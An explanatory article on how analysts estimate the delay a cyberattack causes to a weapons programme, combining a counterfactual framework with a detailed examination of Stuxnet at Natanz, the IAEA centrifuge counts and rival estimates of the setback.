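# Estimating how long a cyberattack delays a weapons or research programme

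## What a setback is and how one is estimated

A setback estimate is a claim about how long an attack has delayed a programme. Officials, intelligence services and outside analysts make such claims after bombings and acts of sabotage, and since about 2010 they have also made them after cyberattacks. The best-known of these cyberattacks is Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked uranium-enrichment machines at Natanz in Iran. A government that believes an attack has delayed a rival's programme by two years may put off a negotiation or an air strike for about that long. Analysts have recently begun to ask how long attacks delay companies that develop artificial intelligence.

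The claim "the attack set the programme back two years" has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies a milestone and a counterfactual. The milestone is the result being delayed, such as enough enriched uranium for one bomb, a finished bomb or an arsenal of thirty bombs. A single attack can delay these by quite different amounts. The counterfactual is the course the programme would have taken without the attack, and the delay is measured against it.

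A setback has to be measured against the progress a programme would have made without the attack. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued that Stuxnet caused Iran "no setback" in the period she examined, while granting that "perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*). She may be right if the comparison is with Iran's own earlier output. But a growing programme can be set back by growing more slowly than it otherwise would have, and nobody can observe the growth that failed to happen. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) make the general point in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a test of forecasting skill built on a computer strategy game, that answers to counterfactual questions usually can't be scored because only one world happens.

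### Interruption, lost output and delay

The interruption is the time for which work stopped or ran below normal. Outsiders tend to learn of it first, since idle machines can turn up in inspectors' reports, and it is easily mistaken for the delay. Its length also depends on what is measured. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) simulates an airport in severe weather. Runway capacity falls and the queues of aircraft grow. When the weather clears, capacity returns at once, but the airport needs more time to work off the backlog. Interruptions measured by runway capacity and by the queue would therefore have different lengths, though both measurements would be correct.

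Lost output is what the programme failed to produce because of the attack, in its own units: kilograms, test launches, hours of computing. Write r₀(t) for production in month t without the attack and r₁(t) for production with it. Lost output is the gap between the two, summed over the months:

L = Σ [r₀(t) − r₁(t)]

On a graph, the output lost to a setback is the area between two curves. Engineers who study the resilience of infrastructure use the same idea, and *Network resilience* (2020) gives a version in which the upper curve is target performance and the lower curve is actual performance. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of upper curve. In *Causal resilience curves*, a study of breakdowns on the Hong Kong metro, Zhang, Hörcher and colleagues (2023) note that the most common measure of this type uses the level of performance before the disruption.

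The level before the attack may be an adequate baseline for a railway whose passenger numbers are steady from week to week, but for a growing programme, using it can miss the entire loss. Suppose a plant made 10 units last month and would have added one unit to its monthly output every month for a year, but an attack freezes output at 10. Output never drops, so the loss is zero when measured against the earlier level, but it is 1 + 2 + … + 12, or 78 units, when measured against the counterfactual in which growth continued.

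Delay is how much later the programme reaches the milestone than it would have otherwise. If T₁ is the date with the attack and T₀ the date without it, then

D = T₁ − T₀

A short argument connects delay to lost output. Let the milestone be N units of material. Without the attack the programme has N units at date T₀. With the attack it has only N − L at that date, where L is the output lost up to then, so it must still make L units. If it makes r units a month from that point, this takes L/r months:

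D ≈ L / r

The relation is exact if r is the average rate the programme actually achieves between T₀ and T₁, but it is approximate in practice because the analyst usually has to guess r. The rate r applies to this later period, not to the day of the attack. A programme that loses 30 units while making 10 a month has lost three months of work, but if it makes 30 a month by the time it nears the milestone, it recovers the 30 units in one month. Early damage to a fast-growing programme may therefore delay a distant milestone only slightly, provided the attack did not also slow the growth.

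The delay an attack causes can differ from the length of the interruption. A hypothetical programme that makes 10 units a month and needs 120 will finish in twelve months if undisturbed. If an attack stops all work for three months, the programme loses 30 units and finishes three months late, so the delay equals the interruption. If the attack instead cuts production by 30% for three months, the programme loses 3 units a month, or 9 in all, and finishes only 9/10 of a month late.

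### Slack and the critical path

So far we have assumed that the programme was waiting only for the material. A real project has many tasks, some of which must follow others and some of which run in parallel. The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest, so it sets the finishing date. A task off this path has slack, which is how long it can be delayed before the finishing date moves.

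Suppose the 120 units of material are for a device whose other parts take 14 months to build. Without a disruption, the material is ready after 12 months, which leaves two months of slack. The three-month stop delays the material to month 15 and the device by one month. The 30% loss delays the material only to month 12.9, so the device is still on time.

| Attack on the invented programme | Interruption | Lost output | Delay to 120 units | Delay to the device, with two months' slack |
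|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 3 months | 30 units | 3 months | 1 month |
| Loss of 30% | 3 months | 9 units | 0.9 months | None |

Damage off the critical path can also delay a project. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009), which models mathematically how far an outside power could delay a country's first nuclear weapons, opens with a toy example. Each task on the critical path takes four weeks, and interference adds two. One task off the path takes twelve weeks and has two weeks of slack, and interference adds six. Interfering with any single critical task delays the project by two weeks, but interfering with the twelve-week task delays it by four, because two of the six added weeks use up its slack and the critical path then runs through it.

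Brown and colleagues' main case, an invented country with a project of about 200 tasks, shows how much the choice of milestone matters. The country finishes its first weapons in 260 weeks, about 68 of which come after it has the highly enriched uranium, so the uranium arrives around week 192. Brown and colleagues calculate that a country which simply bought the uranium would still need 208 weeks, because about 140 weeks of preparation have to come before the final 68. Those preparations normally run in parallel with enrichment and, on these figures, have 52 weeks of slack. Losing a year in enrichment would therefore delay the weapon by a year, while losing a year in the preparations would not delay it.

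An analyst who knows how badly an enrichment plant was damaged can estimate fairly directly how much enriched uranium it failed to produce. To estimate how long the attack delayed a bomb, the analyst also needs to know what else the programme was waiting for, which outsiders rarely know.

### Four ways to build a counterfactual

Analysts always have to estimate T₀. They often have to estimate T₁ too, because they publish their figures long before the programme reaches the milestone, and some programmes never reach it. A published delay may therefore be the difference between two forecasts. There are four main ways to estimate the unobserved date.

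The simplest method is to extend the earlier trend. It needs only the programme's own record, and it assumes that the trend would have continued. Analysts can still extend the same short record in different ways. If the invented programme made 6, 8 and 10 units in the three months before a three-month stop, an analyst who holds output at 10 gets a loss of 30 units, while one who continues the rise to 12, 14 and 16 gets 42. The main weakness is that other things change at the same time. Machines wear out and sanctions take effect, so the trend might have changed without an attack. Zhang and colleagues find a related fault in studies that compare a metro's bad days with its "typical" days. Breakdowns are more common at peak hours, under heavy demand and in bad weather, which would have made service worse anyway. An attacker's timing is even less random, because the attack may come just when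 a programme is about to expand.

Comparison with a similar programme that nobody attacked deals with some of this, since sanctions or a shortage of parts might affect both. The Hong Kong study uses a refined form called synthetic control. Zhang and colleagues take many days without incidents and weight them so that their average resembles the disrupted day in the respects that matter, and this average stands in for the day as it would have been. They have records of more than 4.85 million trips per weekday to draw on. The trouble with secret weapons programmes is that there are very few of them and they differ in size, technology and aims. Nor is the comparison programme always untouched. A second country that hears of the attack may shut down its own machines for inspection, in which case the comparison makes the delay look too small. (Metro researchers have the same problem when a failure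 at one station crowds the next.)

A third approach is to model the process step by step: list the tasks, give each a duration, and compute the finishing date with and without the damage. The Brown model does this, and it also lets the victim respond by choosing another enrichment technology or by paying to speed up tasks. Formally, the interfering power picks the set of tasks X that makes the finishing date as late as possible, knowing that the country will then pick the plan that makes it as early as possible. To estimate a delay one needs only the second half of this:

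D = (earliest finish given X) − (earliest finish with no interference)

With two tasks held up, the 260-week project takes 356 weeks if the country never notices and keeps to its old plan, and 348 weeks if it notices and adapts as well as it can. The delay is therefore 96 weeks in the first case and 88 in the second. Adapting saves only eight weeks here, which gives some support to the modellers' view that the project had unavoidable weak points.

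The weakness of step-by-step models is their assumptions. In this one, the costs are fictitious, and the model assumes that each act of interference adds a fixed number of weeks, that all interference takes place before the project begins, and that the country schedules its work perfectly. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) relaxes one of these assumptions by using expected durations instead of fixed ones. People's behaviour under pressure is harder to put into equations. Zhang and colleagues complain that in many metro simulations every passenger walks at the same speed and never changes destination, whereas real passengers reroute or give up and leave. A modeller of a covert programme knows much less about the people in it than a metro modeller knows about passengers.

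Finally, one can ask experts. They may know things that no data series contains, such as how competent the engineers are. The main weakness is that people are bad at judging how long something would have taken in other circumstances, even when the work is their own. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower. Afterwards the developers believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster, and outside experts did worse still: 34 economists and 54 machine-learning researchers had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%. Yet the developers' forecasts for individual tasks were decent, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They could tell a long task from a short one. What they misjudged was the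 difference between two versions of the same work. (The tools have changed since. METR (2026), the research group behind the trial, thinks that late-2025 AI probably did speed developers up, though it still warns that their own estimates of the gain can be quite unreliable.)

Experts on secret programmes also get almost no feedback from which to improve. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS to study this kind of judgement. Since nobody can re-run history, it had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Lee and colleagues similarly use a game. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and play on, so that a forecast about the altered world can be checked against what happens. They caution that skill in a game with rule-based opponents may not carry over to adaptive human adversaries,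 a group that includes the victims of cyberattacks.

Historians have proposed a different remedy in *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), which is for scholars to write down what they expect closed archives to contain before the archives open. This is partly to guard against hindsight bias, the habit of believing afterwards that one had guessed correctly. It would help with some questions about a damaged programme, such as how many machines broke. But no archive contains the date T₀, although an old internal schedule would be a good clue to it.

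### The phases of recovery

A victim's response can shorten or lengthen a delay, so an estimate also depends on how far the victim has recovered. Strzoda and colleagues use the standard stages of planning, absorbing, recovering and adapting. Cyberattacks require finer stages, because the victim may not know for months that anything is wrong.

The first phase is hidden damage, when output falls and the operators blame bad parts or bad luck. An integrity attack, which makes a system give false results while it seems to work normally, may cause no visible drop. If the invented programme runs for three months on false data and then has to discard everything it made, it loses 30 units without a day's interruption. Detection ends this phase. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) counts the loss from the onset of the failure until the system is stable again, and by that measure a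 victim that detects the problem quickly loses less.

When operators detect an attack, they may shut down much more than the attacker damaged, because they no longer know which systems to trust. The time needed for repairs then depends on how quickly they can find spare machines, uninfected computers and people to install them. Analysts who write during the shutdown see the programme at its worst, and they will overestimate the delay if they assume it will stay in that state.

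How much lost time the victim can make up depends on its spare capacity. Suppose the invented programme has made 30 units in three months when the three-month stop begins. It restarts after month six and still needs 90 units. At the old rate of 10 a month, it finishes at the end of month 15, three months late. At 12 a month, it finishes in the middle of month 14, a month and a half late. At 15 a month, it finishes on the original date.

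An attack can have a lasting effect on the pace of work. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* allows for a recovered state that stays below the old level, which could happen if the victim adds checks to every step, cuts its plant off from outside suppliers, or loses engineers to suspicion and arrest. If the invented programme restarts at 8 units a month, a three-month stop makes it finish more than five months late. The pace can also rise. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) describes an adaptation phase after recovery, in which a system learns from the disruption and becomes better able to withstand the next one. A victim may replace its broken machines with a newer type, or a government that feels threatened may double the budget. In the example, any rate above 15 units a month makes D negative, meaning that the attack brought the milestone forward. Barzashka made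 a similar argument about Stuxnet. As Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarises it, the attack exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

The claim that an attack caused a programme to grow needs a counterfactual, as does the claim of a two-year delay. Growth after an attack does not prove that the attack caused it, because the programme may already have planned to expand.

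### Units of uranium enrichment

The Iranian cases concern uranium enrichment, which raises the share of U-235, the isotope a bomb needs, from less than one per cent in natural uranium. A centrifuge does this by spinning uranium in gas form at very high speed. One machine achieves little, so engineers join many in series as a cascade; at Natanz in 2009 a cascade had 164 centrifuges. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains a few per cent of U-235, and further enrichment can make it usable in a weapon. A plant's output can be measured in kilograms of LEU, but a kilogram takes more work the higher its enrichment, so analysts also count separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of the enrichment work a centrifuge does. The choice of unit affects what counts as a loss. If a tenth of the centrifuges break and the operators get more out of the rest, the number of machines falls while separative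 work and LEU production may hold steady or even rise.

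## Stuxnet at Natanz: the damage and the recovery

Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges at the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz while the control room saw normal readings. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, who analysed the code for the security company Symantec, describe its final goal as reprogramming industrial controllers and hiding the changes from the operators. It was therefore an integrity attack that also broke machines. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that President Obama had continued a sabotage campaign, code-named Olympic Games, which began under President Bush. According to Morton's *Stuxnet, Flame, and Duqu*, the newspaper's sources included current and former American, European and Israeli officials involved in the programme.

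The amount of damage the attackers intended is less clear. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, point out that Stuxnet failed if its makers meant to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but may have succeeded, at least for a while, if they meant to break a limited number without being discovered. The three wrote for the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group whose reports are the source of most published figures on the damage.

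### How the malware strained the machines

Stuxnet had several versions. Someone submitted an early one to a virus-scanning service in November 2007, according to *The Stuxnet Virus*, but nobody at the time understood its purpose. Symantec later established that an early version had targeted valves. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), explains that it secretly closed a set of valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module. It was apparently active by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up its first module. ISIS suggests that attacking only a third of the module could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

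The version that analysts connect with the breakages of 2009 and 2010 targeted frequency converters, the devices that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, has a nominal frequency of about 1,064 hertz. At that frequency the wall of its spinning rotor tube moves at 334 metres a second, and the aluminium can withstand speeds of about 440 to 450. In the attack sequence that Symantec understood best, the malware sent commands to raise the frequency to 1,410 hertz, or 443 metres a second, during a 15-minute attack. About 27 days later it sent commands to slow the motors almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. It also disabled the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

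Nobody can work out from the code alone how many centrifuges broke, because these orders could have destroyed nearly all of them or rather few. Albright and colleagues calculated that after 15 minutes a machine would have reached only about 1,324 to 1,381 hertz. That may have been enough to hit a resonance, a speed at which a rotor vibrates until it breaks, but it was below the speed at which the metal was certain to fail. The slow phase may have ended before the machines had lost even 200 hertz. Separate safety systems, which empty the gas out of a cascade when something goes wrong, may also have saved some machines.

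The date of the infection is also approximate. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". That fits a first infection in early or mid-2009. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the malware would have had to arrive on a removable drive, which ISIS thought could have taken months. The attackers released updated versions on 1 March and 14 April 2010, but Iran has revealed little about their effects.

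VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian company, discovered Stuxnet on 17 June 2010 while troubleshooting a client's computer, and made its finding public in July. Symantec published a full analysis on 30 September. The worst recorded damage at Natanz had happened more than four months before the discovery. Dawn reported in February 2011 that ISIS believed the Iranians were unlikely to have known what was breaking their machines.

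### What the inspectors counted

The best physical record comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. About every three months it reported how many cascades at Natanz were enriching uranium. Iran built the plant in modules of 18 cascades, starting with A24 and then A26, and was still filling A28 in 2009. A cascade that is not enriching may still be "under vacuum", which usually means its centrifuges are spinning without uranium gas.

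The counts for May and November 2009 come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) and a November report of the same title (2009). Those for 2010 come from the agency's reports of February, May, September and November that year. ISIS supplies the August 2009 figures and some details of module A26.

| Date | Enriching in A24 | Enriching in A26 | Total enriching | Other cascades in A26 |
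|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2009 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 6 under vacuum |
| 12 August 2009 | 18 | 10 | 28 | 8 under vacuum |
| 2 November 2009 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 12 under vacuum |
| 31 January 2010 | 17 | 6 | 23 | 1 under vacuum, 11 with machines disconnected |
| 24 May 2010 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 7 under vacuum, 5 not |
| 28 August 2010 | 17 | 6 | 23 | 6 under vacuum, 6 not |
| 5 November 2010 | not known | not known | 29 | not known |

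Almost the whole decline took place in A26, in two steps. Between May and November 2009, the total number of enriching cascades fell from 30 to 24, but the six that stopped stayed under vacuum, so most of their machines were presumably still intact. Between November and the end of January, Iran disconnected centrifuges in 11 A26 cascades, while six others in the unit went on enriching. This second step looks like mass breakage, yet the total number of enriching cascades fell by only one. The earlier fall from 30 to 24 is therefore not a count of broken machines.

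The two steps also complicate the dating. A26 had lost two enriching cascades by mid-August 2009 and six by 2 November, although Morton writes that things went smoothly at Natanz until November. In A28, seven cascades were under vacuum at the end of May and none in August. Stuxnet may have caused these earlier problems too. If it did not, the plant had other trouble before the mass disconnection that might have continued without any attack.

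Iran was feeding uranium into 4,920 centrifuges on 31 May 2009 and 3,772 on 28 August 2010. This contradicts a report by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, which cites the IAEA for the claim that Iran increased its number of operating centrifuges during the attack. The number of *installed* machines did rise between those dates, from 7,221 to 8,856, because Iran went on filling A28. In May 2010 fewer than half of the installed machines were enriching.

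Even the figure of 4,920 was calculated by multiplying 30 cascades by 164 machines. *IAEA/Iran* (2009), a leaked cable from the US mission in Vienna, reports that Herman Nackaerts of the IAEA explained the agency's method to member states that June. The agency assumed that all 164 machines in each operating cascade were working, because it had no information on crashed ones. It would therefore have counted a cascade that had lost twenty centrifuges as full.

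### From eleven cascades to 984 machines

In its February 2010 report, the IAEA recorded only that "a number of centrifuges" from the 11 cascades had been disconnected, which could mean any number up to 1,804. Albright and colleagues wrote that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and they inferred from the replacement that these had broken. They do not show the count behind that figure, but they equate it with about six cascades. Six cascades of 164 centrifuges make 984, the number that later writers repeat.

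Morton gives 984 as the exact number of centrifuges removed and, citing the security analyst Ralph Langner, notes that the same number appears often in Stuxnet's code. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because any six full cascades contain 984 machines. Malware written to attack six cascades would contain that number however many machines it broke.

Centrifuges also break without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA told ISIS that the failure rate could reach ten per cent a year. On 2 November 2009 Iran had 5,904 machines in 36 cascades that were either enriching or under vacuum, and at that rate it would have lost about 150 of them in three months. A thousand is nearly seven times as many, so ordinary breakage is a poor explanation if all the machines failed in that quarter. It is more plausible if Iran had let broken machines accumulate in the idle cascades and then removed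 them together, which the IAEA's counts cannot rule out.

Albright and colleagues also considered that the centrifuges in A26 might have been a bad batch, because Iran had made them poorly or used flawed domestic parts in them for the first time. They thought it unusual, though possible, for a second module to be worse than the first, and a bad batch would not explain why the machines took so long to fail.

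In February 2011 ISIS concluded, as quoted in the Iran Times, that Iran had probably limited the damage by "shutting down many centrifuge cascades for months". From outside, a machine that Iran disconnected as a precaution is hard to tell from one that broke, so 984 could be too high. The true number could also be higher, because the operators may have quickly replaced broken machines in the cascades that kept enriching, where the IAEA would not have noticed the loss.

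The evidence that Stuxnet caused the damage is mostly a match in frequencies. In 2008 an official from a government that follows the programme told ISIS that the IR-1's nominal frequency was 1,064 hertz, the same value that Symantec later found in the code. But ISIS could not confirm that Natanz used the Finnish and Iranian frequency converters that the malware looks for, and the IAEA did not know which converters the plant used. ISIS called Stuxnet only "a reasonable explanation" for the damage. Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that hostile software had created problems for a limited number of centrifuges, but Salehi said that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm.

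ISIS also concluded from the 2008 interview that IR-1s broke unusually often even before Stuxnet arrived, because the official had said that Iran ran its machines below the nominal speed to reduce breakage. The later discovery of the valve-closing version weakens that argument. If that version was active by late 2007, sabotage may have caused some of the breakage that looked ordinary in 2008. The plant's earlier record may then not show how it would have performed without an attack, so even the peak of 30 cascades is an uncertain baseline.

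Cato describes about 980 damaged centrifuges as a fifth of the total at Natanz. That is a fifth of the 4,920 machines enriching in May 2009, but only 11% of the 8,692 installed by that November. The installed total is the better denominator here, since most of the disconnected machines were probably idle when Iran removed them.

### Repair and replacement

IR-1 centrifuges break so often that the plant was designed to let workers replace them quickly. In February 2011 Daily Alert, a news digest, carried a report that hundreds of new machines were arriving to replace the lost ones, despite sanctions that banned Iran from buying nuclear equipment. Module A26 still recovered slowly. It had 12 cascades under vacuum in November 2009, one in January 2010, seven in May and six in August. For at least nine months, only six of its cascades were enriching.

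The total then rose quickly. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) counts 4,816 machines enriching in 29 cascades on 5 November 2010, 1,044 more machines than in August. The increase averages 174 machines for each of the six additional cascades, so Iran seems to have been running larger cascades by then and not simply restoring the old ones. The IAEA did not break the November total down by module, so Iran may have repaired A26, started up A28, or done some of both.

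After 17 months, the number of centrifuges enriching was within about 2% of its May 2009 level. The number installed fell from 8,856 in August 2010 to 8,426 in November, while the number enriching rose. Neither figure alone shows how long the interruption lasted, because some of the decline came before the mass disconnection and some of the later increase may have been expansion that Iran had planned anyway.

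Soon afterwards, on 16 November 2010, no cascade at the plant was enriching, but by 22 November Iran had 28 running again. This was the only total halt in the record, and it lasted a week at most. ISIS asked whether Stuxnet had damaged the plant or whether Iran had stopped it to remove the malware. Iran gave no reason, and nobody outside the country could say whether the attack had caused the halt.

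The supply of spare machines may have mattered more than any of these counts. The ISIS analysis of February 2011 estimated that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all. Iran had deployed about 9,000 and lost an estimated 1,000 to routine breakage, and Stuxnet had destroyed perhaps another 1,000, which left enough materials for 1,000 to 4,000 more. Without Stuxnet there would have been enough for 2,000 to 5,000, so on these figures the attack used up between a fifth and a half of the remaining reserve.

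A loss of this kind does not reduce production until the spares run out. If a tenth of 9,000 machines failed every year, Iran would need about 900 replacements a year, and the reserve would last between one and four and a half years, or less if Iran also expanded the number of machines. But the estimate of materials is uncertain, because it depends on what Iran could smuggle in or learn to make, and outsiders could see little of either. A newer type of centrifuge would also ease the limit, since the estimate covers only IR-1s.

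### Security and trust in equipment

In August 2010 Iran blocked traffic from infected sites to the servers that controlled Stuxnet. By September the malware had infected more than 100,000 computers in 155 countries, so people outside Iran also wanted a remedy. Farwell and Rohozinski (2011), in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*, argue that Iran in effect crowdsourced its defence, because security researchers around the world were working out what the malware did and how to remove it. Farwell and Rohozinski took the speed of this response as a reason to doubt the usual claims made for cyberattacks.

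It is harder to say when Natanz itself was safe. Iran's communications minister, Reza Taghipour, claimed his government had dealt with almost all the infected areas. In December, ISIS still did not know when Iran had learned of a threat to the plant, and reported that Western specialists doubted the centrifuge programme was free of Stuxnet.

Removing the malware would not have restored confidence in the equipment. ISIS argued that Iran must feel less secure about the goods its smuggling networks bought abroad. Iran might turn to domestic copies, which would take time to develop and would probably fail more often. The code also contained details of Natanz that suggested an insider had helped, and a government that fears informers may hesitate to build another secret plant.

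These are plausible inferences about Iranian thinking, but ISIS offered little direct evidence for them, and similar caution can have other causes. In November 2010, for example, Iran reduced the number of IR-1 cascades planned for its Fordow site, near Qom, from 16 to 12. ISIS attributed that change to Western intelligence agencies' discovery of the secret site, but someone who knew only about Stuxnet could easily have attributed it to the malware.

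### Growth to 2013

Iran continued to accumulate LEU throughout the period of damage. The IAEA reports cumulative totals in kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes through the centrifuges. Uranium makes up about two thirds of the gas's mass, so Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, multiplies by 0.676 to convert the totals to kilograms of uranium.

| Date | LEU produced since February 2007 (kg of uranium hexafluoride) |
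|---|---|
| 17 November 2008 | 839 |
| 31 May 2009 | 1,339 |
| 22 November 2009 | 1,808 |
| 29 January 2010 | 2,065 |
| 31 October 2010 | 3,183 |

World Nuclear News' *IAEA* gives the totals for 22 November and 29 January, and ISIS gives the last one. The plant made 257 kg between those two dates, in roughly the same weeks that Iran was disconnecting machines in 11 cascades. Monthly output even rose, which is central to the later dispute about delay.

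Cato gives a figure of 8,271 kg for 2013, nearly ten times the 839 kg of 2008, and calls this growth in the "stockpile". According to the IAEA's June 2009 report, the 839 kg was everything Iran had produced since it began operations, so the 2013 figure is probably a production total too. Iran had less LEU in store than it had produced, because it was enriching some of it further. Between February 2010 and February 2011, it fed about 487 kg into the pilot plant at Natanz, which had made about 43.6 kg enriched up to 20% by the end of that period, according to the IAEA (2011). This material is much closer to weapons grade, so a smaller stock of LEU could mean that Iran was nearer to a bomb.

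The plant kept growing too. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) estimate that Iran had needed 5,860 machines for its LEU production over the previous year, well above the 2009 peak, although each machine was doing less enrichment than it had a year earlier. Cato reports that the number in operation kept rising until November 2013, when Iran and six world powers reached an interim agreement. In February 2014 the IAEA (2014) found that Iran had installed no more IR-1s or newer IR-2m machines. Because diplomacy now limited the plant's growth, its later size is little evidence of how far Stuxnet had set it back.

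## How long Stuxnet delayed Iran: the rival estimates

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran range from five years or more to no time at all, and one analyst concluded that the attack helped Iran. Two come from the computer-security industry, one from Ralph Langner, who had studied the code, and one from the Russian company Kaspersky Lab. Others come from American and Israeli officials, including Meir Dagan, who had just retired as head of Israel's Mossad, and the unnamed officials who spoke to David Sanger of the *New York Times*. Gregory Jones, Ivanka Barzashka and the analysts at ISIS worked mainly from the IAEA's figures, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay wrote an academic study of the case.

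| Who | When | Claim | Milestone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | By April 2010 | Three to five years away | A nuclear weapon | Forecast, citing technical problems at Natanz |
| Langner | December 2010 | Two years' setback | The "nuclear program", not further defined | Judgement of a specialist in the code |
| Dagan | January 2011 | Not before 2015 | A bomb | Intelligence forecast |
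| Jones | January 2011 | No delay | Uranium for one bomb | IAEA production figures |
| ISIS | February 2011 | Slower expansion, no delay to LEU | Size of the plant; LEU produced | IAEA counts and production figures |
| Obama administration, through Sanger | June 2012 | 18 months to two years | Ability to build weapons | Internal estimate, method unpublished |
| Barzashka | Spring 2013 | No setback; net benefit to Iran | Enrichment capacity | IAEA inventories |
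| Kaspersky Lab | By spring 2013 | Five years or more | A nuclear weapon | None quoted |
| Lindsay | July 2013 | A temporary slowdown at best | Rate of enrichment | Academic case study |

Some of these claims can be true together, because they concern different milestones. The first and third are not delays at all.

### Forecasts of the first bomb

According to Jones, US officials were saying by April 2010 that technical problems at Natanz left Iran three to five years from being able to produce a nuclear weapon. That was two months before VirusBlokAda discovered Stuxnet. The Cato Institute later described the same range as an early, exaggerated estimate of how far Stuxnet had set Iran back. If it was referring to these official statements, it treated the time Iran still needed as the delay Stuxnet had caused. The two would be equal only if Iran would already have had a weapon without the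 attack.

In January 2011 Dagan told Israeli newspapers that Iran would not be able to make a bomb until 2015, but we can't work out a delay from that without knowing what date he would have given had there been no attack. He may also have had other causes in mind. The Washington Times (2011) reported that his view agreed with a recent US intelligence analysis, which found that Iran was struggling to buy the equipment it needed to build more centrifuges and run them properly. The newspaper also called sabotage a likely cause.

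Within weeks the new head of Israel's military intelligence contradicted him. He said that sanctions had not held up the programme and that Iran could produce bombs within two years, Dawn reported. The two senior Israelis' forecasts for the same programme differed by about two years. That gap is as large as the whole delay the Obama administration later estimated, so a change in such forecasts is weak evidence of an attack's effect.

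Jones argued that broken centrifuges could not explain the official forecasts of three to five years. Earlier estimates had put Iran a year or less from a weapon, so the time needed would have had to at least triple. Yet the number of cascades enriching uranium had fallen by only 20 to 23%. He calculated that even if output had fallen by the same proportion for the whole 18 months, Iran would have lost about four months of production.

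Jones's arithmetic shows that the centrifuges alone do not explain the officials' forecasts, but officials may have been forecasting more than the supply of uranium. They may have allowed time for Iran to decide to build a weapon, or to make one work. Jones estimated that Iran could turn 1,900 kg of LEU into 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one bomb, in about two and a half months, and that it could make the mechanical parts in less than a year. If the parts took ten months and Iran began both tasks together, the uranium would be ready more than seven months before the parts, so losing a few months' production of LEU would not delay the bomb.

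### The claims of two years

Langner's two-year estimate appeared in the *Jerusalem Post* in December 2010. *Stuxnet Virus Set Back Iran’s Nuclear Program by 2 Years*, a post by masterwit on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the newspaper's report, which credits the estimate to "a top German computer consultant". A commenter on the post says Langner's main reason was that Iran would have to wipe all its machines to be sure the malware had gone.

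This argument has some merit, since foreign specialists still doubted that Natanz was clean. But cleaning up the computers would delay the programme only if enrichment had to wait for it. Natanz kept enriching throughout, apart from a halt of at most a week in November 2010, and 29 cascades were running a month before Langner gave his figure. Langner was an authority on the code, which is a separate matter from the plant's output. His later study, *To kill a centrifuge*, combines analysis of the code with intelligence about the plant's design. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Kaspersky Lab's estimate of five years or more from Barzashka's article, but gives no calculation to support it.

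The estimate of 18 months to two years deserves more weight, because the officials behind it could have seen secret intelligence on Iran's plans. Sanger's *New York Times* article, which the Irish Times republished as *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, attributes the range to "internal Obama administration estimates". The Irish Times version also includes the reply from sceptics inside and outside the government, who pointed out that enrichment had steadily recovered. In an interview with Michigan Public (2012), Sanger called the range the official internal estimate and said it referred to Iran's "progress and weapons capability". In the article, however, the officials were judging the sabotage programme, which may have included more than the attacks of 2009 and 2010.

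Sanger also gave the best reason to think the production figures miss part of the delay. He said that while centrifuges were breaking, Iran fired people and took machines offline to find the fault, and that nobody will ever know whether it would otherwise have built far better centrifuges. That kind of loss would not appear in monthly output for years. But Iran did keep developing better machines during the worst months at the main plant. The IAEA reported that between late October 2009 and early February 2010, Iran was feeding uranium into small cascades of two newer models, the IR-2m and IR-4, at the pilot plant. The agency's figures cannot show how fast that work would have gone without Stuxnet.

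The sources also disagree about when Iran lost the centrifuges. The *Times* article, in an extract published as the Atlantic Council's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, places the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges a few weeks after Stuxnet was detected around the world, which means the summer of 2010. The inspectors' counts place the mass disconnection about half a year earlier. Between late May and late August 2010, the number of enriching cascades fell by only one, and the number of installed machines rose. Iran may have replaced a second group of broken machines so fast that the inspectors missed them, or Sanger's sources may have had the order of events wrong. Outsiders can't tell which losses the estimate includes until someone publishes it.

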